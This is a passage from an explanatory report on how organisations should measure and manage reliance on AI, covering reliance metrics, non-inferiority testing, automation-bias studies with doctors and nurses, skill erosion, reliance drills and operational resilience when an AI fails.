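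Someone who always knew which of the two sources to believe would have scored 78.0%, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and forms of assistance, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone.

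Still, people were a more promising check on the AI than another AI would have been. On the questions set aside for testing, the correlation in errors was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies.

### Deferring, scrutinising or collaborating

How a person and an AI should work together depends on how often only the person is right and how often only the AI is right. The smaller of these two percentages is the most that choosing between their answers can add to the accuracy of the better one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, this limit was 12.7 percentage points. If only the person is right in just 0.2% of all cases, even a perfect choice between the answers would add no more than 0.2 points.

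| Accuracy and overlap | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|
| The AI is much more accurate, and the person is rarely right when it is wrong | Defer to the AI |
| The AI is more accurate overall, but the person is better on cases that staff can recognise | Let the AI do most of the work and scrutinise those cases |
| They are about equally accurate and make different mistakes | Collaborate, with each answering separately and someone looking into the disagreements |
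| They are about equally accurate and make the same mistakes | Use the cheaper one and look for a different kind of check |

The freight company might find that the AI is better on most goods but clerks are better on second-hand machinery, in which case it can send the machinery to a clerk. But if the declarations that clerks handle better look like all the others, the company can't use the clerks' advantage without checking every declaration.

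A person and an AI working together do better than either alone in fewer cases than one might expect. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors do not naturally differ enough from people's to guarantee that combining the two improves forecasts, and that prompting the models to err differently helped little. In health care, Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the two together did better than either alone less often than expected.

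One reason is that people count the same evidence twice. A loan officer who has read an applicant's credit file may feel surer when the AI agrees with her, even though its answer is based on the same file. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat shared evidence as independent, and finds that their expected loss rises as the overlap grows. Another reason is that seeing the AI's answer can lead people to repeat its mistakes, as happened in the study by Shi and colleagues. It is therefore better for people to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

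### A formal definition of reliance

Deciding when to follow the AI takes two different abilities, and common measures of reliance mix them up. Many experimenters define reliance only by whether the advice was right, which can produce contradictions. For example, a person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to follow it too little, yet most of her mistakes may have come from following it when it was wrong.

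Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as:

γ = Pr[a = y(AI) | y(AI) ≠ y(H)]

This is the probability that the final decision, a, matches the AI's recommendation, y(AI), given that the recommendation differs from the person's own answer, y(H). The definition leaves out cases where they agree, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. If a loan officer and an AI agree on 900 of 1,000 applications, an officer who ignored the AI would still match it 90% of the time.

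Suppose that on each of the other 100 applications, either the AI or the officer is right, but not both. Sixty come from people with salaries, and the AI is right on 50 of those. Forty come from self-employed people, and the AI is right on only 10 of those, while the officer is right on the other 30. The best policy is to follow the AI for salaried applicants and the officer for the rest, which gives the right decision on 80 applications. The appropriate level of reliance is therefore 60%.

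Anna follows the AI on 60 applications that she picks at random. Her level of reliance is exactly right, but on average she makes only 52 correct decisions, because she follows the AI on the wrong applications. Ben relies on the AI too much by always following it, yet he makes 60 correct decisions.

Guo and colleagues call Anna's shortfall "discrimination loss" and Ben's "reliance loss". They separate the two by calculating the best score anyone could achieve at the same level of reliance. At Anna's 60%, the best possible score is 80, so her whole loss of 28 decisions comes from failing to tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. At Ben's 100%, he got the best possible score, 60, so his whole loss of 20 comes from following the AI too often. Anna needs to know which applicants the AI misjudges, since telling her to trust it less would not help.

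The researchers used this method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Participants followed it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of collaboration.

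The method requires a record of the person's answer from before she saw the AI's, and most workplaces do not keep one. It also covers only the choice between those two answers, so it misses cases where the person and the AI together come up with a third.

### Showing that the AI is no worse

An organisation can estimate expected losses only from a sample of cases, and a small sample can be misleading. A trial that finds no significant difference between the AI and the clerks does not show that they are equally good, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

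A non-inferiority test deals with this by having the organisation set a margin in advance: how much worse the AI could be and still be acceptable. The AI passes if, allowing for chance, even the largest plausible shortfall is within the margin.

Suppose the freight company sets a margin of one percentage point, and the AI and the clerks each get 3% of their declarations wrong in the trial. With 500 declarations each, the company can be 95% confident that the AI is no more than 1.8 points worse, which exceeds the margin, so the AI fails. With 2,000 each, that limit falls to 0.9 points and the AI passes, although the measured error rates are the same. The company needs fewer declarations if the AI and the clerks handle the same ones and tend to make the same mistakes.

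The margin should reflect the cost of an error. The AI saves £11 of work on each declaration, so if an error costs £500, the company breaks even when the AI's error rate is 2.2 percentage points higher. If an error costs £5,000, it breaks even at 0.22 points. Demonstrating a difference that small would take more than 32,000 declarations in each group being compared.

The company should compare each new version of the AI with the clerks' original results as well as with the version it replaces. If it compared each version only with the last and let the error rate rise by up to one percentage point each time, five yearly replacements could add five points.

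An AI that makes no mistakes in a test may still make rare errors. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the probability that it gets n cases in a row right is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 2,995. So about 3,000 error-free cases are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. If the AI makes one error in the test, about 4,700 cases are needed. By the same reasoning, the 20 error-free sets of documents in *Counting the Bandages* are compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

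Lonkar warns that the calculation assumes independent cases. Three thousand invoices from one supplier may all use the same template, and an AI that can read one can probably read them all. Testing for several kinds of error together also takes more cases. If there are five kinds, an organisation that wants to be 95% confident about all five kinds of error together could require 99% confidence for each, which takes about 4,600 error-free cases.

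### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Testing alone cannot practically confirm that a system meets aviation's strictest target, which is less than one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours.

An AI that reads documents or scans can build up test cases much faster than an aircraft can build up flight hours. To show an error rate below 1 in 10 million, it would need to process 30 million cases without an error. A large company might have that many on file, but someone has to know the right answer to each one. If the people who supplied the answers were wrong once in 1,000, the test would contain about 30,000 wrong answers, and the AI's few real errors would be hard to pick out among them.

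Old cases may also differ from new ones. Thirty million scans from last year include none from a scanner the hospital buys next month. If the supplier changes the model, strictly speaking the count starts again, unless the developers can show that the change could not affect the results.

Engineers therefore combine tests with evidence about how they designed and built the system, and add independent protection. If an AI and a separate safety device each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in a million. Demonstrating each part's failure rate would take only about 3,000 tests without a failure. But if their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. So the organisation must also show that the failures are unrelated, and it cannot do that with a few thousand tests of each part.

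### When there is nothing to replace

All these comparisons need a baseline, which is hardest to choose when nobody did the task before. Suppose an island has no skin specialist, and its clinic wants an AI to decide which patients with suspicious moles should travel to a mainland hospital. At present, 8 in 20 islanders with melanoma get treatment in time. The AI would find 15 of the 20. A specialist would find 18, and the health service expects any screening programme to find at least 17.

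The AI is a clear improvement on no service, and refusing it would leave seven people in every 20 without timely treatment. This is the best argument for comparing the AI with what people would otherwise have, but this can set a very low standard. Like the tenants' chatbot, the AI could also leave some people worse off, by wrongly reassuring islanders who already travel to the mainland when they are worried. If the clinic could send photographs to a specialist, it should compare the AI with that.

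An absolute standard, such as finding 17 of every 20 cases, protects patients who cannot judge the service and gives islanders the same guarantee as everyone else. It also stops a provider from defending a poor service on the grounds that the alternative is worse. But somebody has to choose the number, and a strict standard can leave people with no service.

Comparing the AI with the best available expert shows what patients are missing. Without that comparison, the health service may stop trying to recruit a specialist once the AI is in place. Emanuel and Khosla dispute the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Even if Wachter is right, such care could help people who have no doctor. If no specialist will come to the island, requiring the AI to be as accurate as a specialist doesn't help the people who live there.

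The wording of a question can also hide the choice of baseline. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone would really want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. Most people would probably say no because an emergency room has doctors, but they might answer differently if they were on a ship a week from port with no doctor aboard.

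The island clinic has good reason to use all three baselines, each for a different decision. Whether to start should depend on how the AI compares with what islanders do now. An absolute limit makes most sense for harm the service itself could cause, such as wrongly reassuring people who would otherwise have travelled. The gap between the AI and a specialist should determine how hard the health service keeps looking for something better.

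### A minimum accuracy for nurses

When an absolute standard is used alone, the accuracy an AI needs can depend on who uses it and for what task. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) used a simulation to calculate how accurate an AI must be to keep errors below a chosen level. Keeping errors below 10% required an accuracy of about 0.89 for a new nurse doing complex work and 0.81 for a nurse with ten years' experience doing simple work.

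The main model assumes that an error happens only when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

A new nurse on a complex task follows the AI more often as it gets more accurate. The share of the time she follows it is about 0.671 + 0.301A, where A is the AI's accuracy. When A is 0.894, she follows the AI 94% of the time and the AI is wrong 10.6% of the time, so the error rate is 0.94 × 0.106, or just under 10%.

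This result depends mostly on the target. A new nurse in this model nearly always follows the AI, and a nurse who always followed it would need its accuracy to be 0.90 to stay below the 10% target. The required accuracy rises to 0.95 for a 5% target and falls to 0.78 for a 20% target. Tajima did not take these targets from a clinical standard.

The figures for reliance come from nine averages from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers, again not nurses, used an AI to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and complexity on earlier theory, and describes the thresholds as illustrative. The paper's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the accuracy of language models on complex clinical tasks comes from studies published in 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models.

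The main model also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. In a second version, Tajima let nurses make mistakes too. If a new nurse is right only 60% of the time without the AI, the required accuracy on complex work rises slightly, to 0.92. The change matters more for experienced nurses on simple tasks, who reject the AI's advice more often. If they are right 70% of the time or less when they do so, even a perfect AI cannot bring errors below 10%. In a third version, nurses catch some of the AI's mistakes, which lowers the required accuracy. For a new nurse on complex work with a 20% error target, it drops from 0.78 to 0.52 if the nurse follows wrong advice half as often.

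Meeting or missing one of these thresholds does not show whether the nurse does better with the AI than without it. Suppose a new nurse working alone makes the wrong decision in 40% of complex cases, and the hospital gives her an AI with an accuracy of 0.80. Under the second version of the model, her error rate falls to about 22%. The AI prevents almost half of her errors but still fails the 10% standard. The hospital should give those cases to a senior colleague if one is available who would get 95% of them right. But if nobody else is on the ward at night, rejecting the AI would leave patients with the 40% error rate.

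The simulation also counts every error equally. An error rate of 10% might be tolerable for choosing between two similar wound dressings but would be far too high for calculating insulin doses.

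## Can people catch an AI's mistakes and keep the skill to do the task?

Most schemes for deciding how far to rely on an AI allow more reliance if a person checks its output or can take over from it. Checking works only if people notice when the AI is wrong, and taking over works only if they can still do the task. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

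One reason people miss an AI's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation without examining it properly. Psychologists were already studying it in the 1990s.

### How well do doctors check an AI's answers?

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answers and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

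The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and only one physician did worse overall. This is a clear improvement for physicians who would otherwise work alone.

The results look worse if the physicians' job is to check the AI. The study's counts imply this breakdown:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
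| Physician right at first | 473 decisions, 467 right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 right at the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in only 31 of those (34%). They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right (10%). The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who used it.

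This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up and used only questions for which the AI system had rated its evidence as sufficient. In a clinic, a doctor could examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

The citations seem to have affected which mistakes the physicians caught. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the physician thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of those 23 decisions, but in only 2 of the other 25. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

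But the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer tempting may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations might not have caused the change of mind. With only 23 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for how often physicians gave up a correct answer in these cases is also wide, from about 47% to 83%.

### Would any bad advice do the same?

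Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

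The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations and use other resources, but about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those given the flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, after statistical adjustment. If the three cases without planted errors were unaffected, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points.

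Bad advice from a colleague or an out-of-date textbook might have lowered people's scores just as much. The trial cannot rule this out because nobody received the same wrong advice from a person. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

The objection affects the choice of remedy. If people trust an AI more than a colleague who gives the same advice, changing how the AI presents its answers might help. If they trust both equally, the organisation has a more general problem with how its staff check advice. Either way, a hospital that counts on doctors to catch the AI's errors has a problem, because these doctors had been trained to look for errors and still missed many.

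*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a nursing study that does include a comparison with no AI. The researchers, who published the study in *npj Digital Medicine*, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave higher ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and lower ratings to those who were not.

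Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53–67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages refer to a score based on the ratings, not to the number of mistakes. The results show that a misleading prediction can be worse than no prediction, even in cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Highlighting the relevant data next to the prediction did not significantly change the results.

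*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI was wrong. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Any scheme that relies on human checks for difficult tasks may therefore have the weakest checks where the organisation most needs them.

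### An early experiment with consultants

Even experts may not recognise which tasks an AI does badly. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. About half were given tasks that suited GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Those who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it.

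The others had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

| Consultants' help | Correct answers | Average time | Score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who did worst produced the most coherent answers, so a manager might well have preferred their reports to the correct ones. The introduction to prompting did not keep the consultants from making mistakes, perhaps because it encouraged them to use GPT-4 more.

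GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment is a poor guide to which business problems AI gets wrong now. Better models also make fewer mistakes for people to miss, but the newer study of physicians gives little reason to assume that people catch a larger share of those that remain.

### The competence shadow

In all these experiments, people judged a specific answer or prediction. Checking is harder when the AI has left something out, like the penicillin allergy missing from a patient's summary. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that such omissions are a particular danger in safety engineering. An engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards may look for fewer hazards than one who starts without a list.

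Suppose a company is building a robot to help elderly people at home. An AI lists mechanical failures and collisions, and everything on the list is correct. But a resident with dementia may not understand the robot's warning sound, and the list does not mention this. Siddique gives four reasons why an engineer reviewing the list might miss it too:

- The list suggests what sort of thing counts as a hazard, so the engineer thinks about moving parts rather than confused residents.
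- Checking the listed hazards uses up time that the engineer could have spent looking for others.
- An engineer who thinks of something the AI did not mention may doubt that it matters.
- Managers see that the AI produced a draft in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

Siddique puts illustrative numbers on these effects. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, the four effects leave only about 10% of the engineer's normal ability to find what the AI missed. The expected share of hazards found is then:

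0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer and the AI together find 68%, less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer makes a list before asking the AI for additions, Siddique's formula gives about 90%.

Nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, and the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. By the same formula, an engineer who kept about 67% of that ability would do as well with the AI's list as alone. Siddique also calculates that the original arrangement would do no harm if the AI found at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula and numbers give about 84%.

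Siddique also recommends that people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, which finds 88% in the example. However, that example has three engineers instead of one. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% an engineer finds alone. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from adding two engineers.

The argument is still a good reason to test for omissions separately. A company could give some engineers the AI's list and others a blank page, allow both groups the same amount of time, and compare the hazards they find. Counting mistakes in the AI's list would not reveal the hazards it omits.

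### Do people lose skills that they hand over to AI?

Checking often takes the same skill as doing the task, so people who lose that skill could become worse both at catching the AI's mistakes and at doing the task without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

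A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) states that the 19 doctors were experienced and had been using AI for only about 12 weeks.

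Skill loss would look like this, but a before-and-after study cannot show that AI caused the decline. The patients might have been different, or the doctors busier. If doctors used the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining examinations would have had a lower detection rate even if nobody's skill had changed. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. A stronger study would assign AI to some doctors at random, then test everyone without it. Testing them again a few months later would show whether any lost skill came back.

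Studies of airline pilots cover a much longer period of automation. Park and colleagues report that 38–44% of pilots in simulator studies failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Simulators can safely test whether pilots can cope when the automation is off. But a single test of working pilots measures only their current skill, so it can't establish whether that skill has declined or whether automation is the cause.

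The studies also leave some doubt about which skills fade. Park and colleagues write that pilots kept their physical flying skills while their thinking skills declined. Yet according to the title of one of the two papers they cite for this, by Haslbeck and Hörmann, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Pilots may well lose different skills at different speeds, so an airline should test each skill separately.

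*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm whose software had taken over the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly, a loss they had not noticed while the software was running. One case cannot establish how common such unnoticed losses are, but a firm that relies on its accountants as a fallback should have them do the work without the software from time to time.

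People can also fail to learn a skill at all. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not have this disadvantage. Because the experiment had a control group, it is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But its subjects were still learning, so it is more relevant to training new staff than to whether experienced staff forget their skills.

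Losing some skills matters more than losing others. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* contrasts slower mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators are reliable, with a broader loss of reasoning, writing and judgement. That would be worse because people need those abilities for many tasks, including judging whether an AI is right. The colonoscopy and pilot studies are about particular skills, so they don't show that a broader loss is happening.

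### A model of irreversible dependency

Park and colleagues go further and argue that people could become permanently dependent on AI once it is good enough. Their mathematical model follows a group's skill, H, and the share of work it delegates to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at this rate:

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, which slows as people delegate more and so practise less, and the second represents forgetting, which speeds up. α sets the speed of learning, β sets the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small number that lets even a complete beginner learn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is greater than their own skill, and when others around them delegate.

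People delegate because the AI is better, their skill fades, and the AI's advantage grows, which leads them to delegate more. In simulations, the group keeps more than 80% of its skill when K is below 0.80, 59% at 0.85, and 16% at 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85, and estimate that GPT-4 had reached it by March 2023.

To estimate how fast pilots forget, the researchers treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because the two can be very different. If every pilot got slightly worse, and 38% of them slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, the failure rate would be 38% even though the average pilot had lost very little skill.

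Park and colleagues spread the 38% loss over 240 months of flying, which gives a forgetting rate of −ln(1 − 0.38)/240, or about 0.002 a month. If pilots had actually lost 5% of their skill, the rate would be about a ninth as high.

The model reproduces the results for pilots, colonoscopy, students and satellite navigation, but this is weak support. In each case the researchers chose the forgetting rate that matched a single result, so the model was bound to fit. They also fitted it to 102 average scores in international maths tests from 15 countries, using internet access to represent delegation. The fit was close, but many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same two decades. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence concerns how fast skills decay, and that nobody has observed the threshold.

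The equation also doesn't support the claim that the loss is irreversible. If people stop using AI, D becomes 0 and their skill grows back in the equation, slowly at first and then faster. Someone who has lost all skill is in the same position as a beginner, and beginners become pilots every year. A lost skill could be much harder to recover if nobody were left to teach it. Park and colleagues represent this by making ε very small, so slow recovery is an assumption of their model, not a result.

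### Warnings and other signals

The cheapest remedy is to tell people to be careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people recruited online. The participants answered two difficult reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. Some participants saw the advice as it was, and the rest saw one of three modified versions:

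- The advice ended with a disclaimer telling people to verify it.
- Coloured highlighting marked the words the model was less certain of.
- The advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

The changes generally made people less likely to follow bad advice, but often less willing to follow good advice too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. That result was only narrowly significant, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. None of the three versions significantly improved people's final answers.

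A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But each person in the experiment saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same warning every day will learn to ignore it.

Rating each answer may work better. In a randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

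This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the trial was randomised and measured the physicians' diagnoses. The trial does not show which part of the signal helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes a model makes on its own. Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies often get the same questions wrong. On those questions, the traffic light could be green when it should be red.

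### Making people decide first

Another approach is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's, so they practise the whole task each time. Siddique cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is not enough on its own to keep people from accepting its mistakes. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all decided first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI was wrong.

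Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answer. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the studies. When it disagreed with the professionals, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice, and the AI improved average accuracy by only a few percentage points.

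Nobody in those studies saw the AI's opinion first, so we can't tell from them whether the order made people stubborn. People also ignore good advice in other arrangements. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The main drawback of having people decide before they see the AI's answer is that it takes longer, because they do the whole task and then read the answer as well. For routine work, an organisation could have people decide first on only a random sample of cases. It would avoid most of the extra time and still learn how often its staff and the AI disagree, and which is usually right.

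### Scheduled practice

If skills fade through disuse, regular practice should help. The FAA already recommends that airline pilots fly manually when their workload is low. Park and colleagues simulated a stricter rule requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI. With a very capable AI (K = 0.9), the simulated group had 92% more skill under this rule than without it.

In the model, the rule raised the group's skill only from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full skill, so the group still lost about 70% of it. Even with 40% of tasks done without AI, skill reached only 0.53. An organisation would need far more practice than one day a week if it believed the model, and would have no good reason to choose 20% if it doubted it.

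The evidence that practice helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours. A hospital could find its own number by having doctors do some examinations without AI and checking whether their detection rates hold steady. This practice should not lead to missed cancers, so when a radiologist reads a scan, for example, the AI could hide its result until the radiologist has finished, then show anything it found that the radiologist did not.

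### Reliance drills

An organisation can also test its staff by planting mistakes in the AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that many companies send to see which employees click on them.

The main example is a drill at a hospital where doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. First, the hospital decides what sort of mistake to plant, such as a small but important piece of wrong medical advice, and then assesses the risks. The AI includes the mistake in perhaps one email in 1,000, and the system stops the email if the doctor tries to send it. Afterwards, the hospital checks that the drill did no harm. Finally, it helps doctors who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training if necessary.

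The most serious risk of a drill is that a planted mistake could hurt someone. Hunter and colleagues reply that managers can avoid running drills during emergencies, let staff suspend drills and make sure they can stop a drill in time. Where managers can't be confident of stopping it in time, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they should use only a separate training environment. Drills there are less realistic, because people who know they are in a test will probably be more careful.

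Staff may also resent being tricked, become anxious or stop trusting good advice. Hunter and colleagues suggest monitoring morale and explaining after each drill that the AI is useful but fallible. This may help, but doctors could still start to reject correct advice after a debriefing, so a hospital would have to measure whether they do. It would also be fairer to tell staff in advance that drills will happen, without saying when.

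Some staff might avoid the drills by using an AI that the hospital does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose explaining to them why outside systems may be unreliable or insecure. This seems a weak deterrent, because staff who fear failing a drill have a reason to ignore the explanation. They would have less reason to avoid the drills if the hospital did not punish those who failed.

A single doctor's results are also too imprecise to justify punishment. If one in 1,000 emails were a drill, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day would face about nine drills a year. If the doctor caught six of the nine mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Fifty doctors would face about 440 drills in total, enough to estimate the group's average to within about five percentage points. The hospital could use that average to work out whether the check is worthwhile.

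The planted mistakes also have to be ones the doctors would not make themselves. If a doctor misses a mistake about a rare drug, the cause may be a gap in knowledge rather than too much trust in the AI. Giving some doctors similar questions without AI would help separate these two causes.

Hunter and colleagues recommend making drills a standard practice but report no trial of them. They propose one with at least 150 medical students in three groups. The first group would work without AI, the second would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two planted mistakes, with feedback on whether they noticed. If the third group then followed fewer of the AI's genuine mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, that would be good evidence that drills work.

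## What happens to the task if the AI fails or is withdrawn?

Staff need a way to do the work when the AI gives no answer, even if they are good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a bank uses an outside company's AI to check payments for signs of money laundering. The AI is accurate and well documented, and staff review its alerts carefully. If the supplier's computers fail, the bank must still either let payments through unchecked or hold up its customers' wages and rent.

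Accuracy can even make the problem worse, because the more reliable an AI is, the less prepared an organization may be to lose it. A bank is unlikely to scrap its old way of checking payments for an AI that often fails, but it may well do so for one that has worked for two years.

### How much disruption a service can stand

UK rules on operational resilience start from the service rather than the technology behind it. A financial firm has to identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption the service may suffer, for example four hours without payments. The firm then has to work out which people, systems and suppliers the service needs, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The transitional period ended in 2025. Shelby points out that the rules apply to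 AI as they do to any other technology.

### The criticality-substitutability matrix

In July 2026, Shelby proposed a way to apply these rules to AI, in five steps:

1. The firm lists every AI that each important service uses, including AI inside software it has bought. Such lists are often incomplete, because a team can add AI to its work without telling whoever keeps the register.
2. The firm grades each AI by how critical it is to the service and how easily the service could continue without it.
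3. The firm extends the impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as downtime.
4. The firm arranges a fallback and tests it by using it.
5. The firm looks at everything it gets from each AI provider and prepares to replace that provider.

For the second step, Shelby divides AI into three classes. An AI is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, within its impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback and the service would be lost without the AI. Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers.

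| Tier | The AI's role | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical and irreducible | Inform the board, get evidence of the provider's resilience, plan for an exit, and redesign the service so that something else could replace the AI |
| 2 | Highly critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running the service without the AI, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
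| 3 | Less critical, but irreducible | Contain and monitor the AI, and make sure it does not spread into critical services |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Use ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

The table has no tier for a less critical AI that is degradable, though ordinary monitoring is probably enough for that too.

The matrix leaves each firm to judge where high criticality begins and how much effort and time is acceptable to replace an AI, so two banks could put the same AI in different tiers. Shelby acknowledges this and suggests that a future version could score that effort and time.

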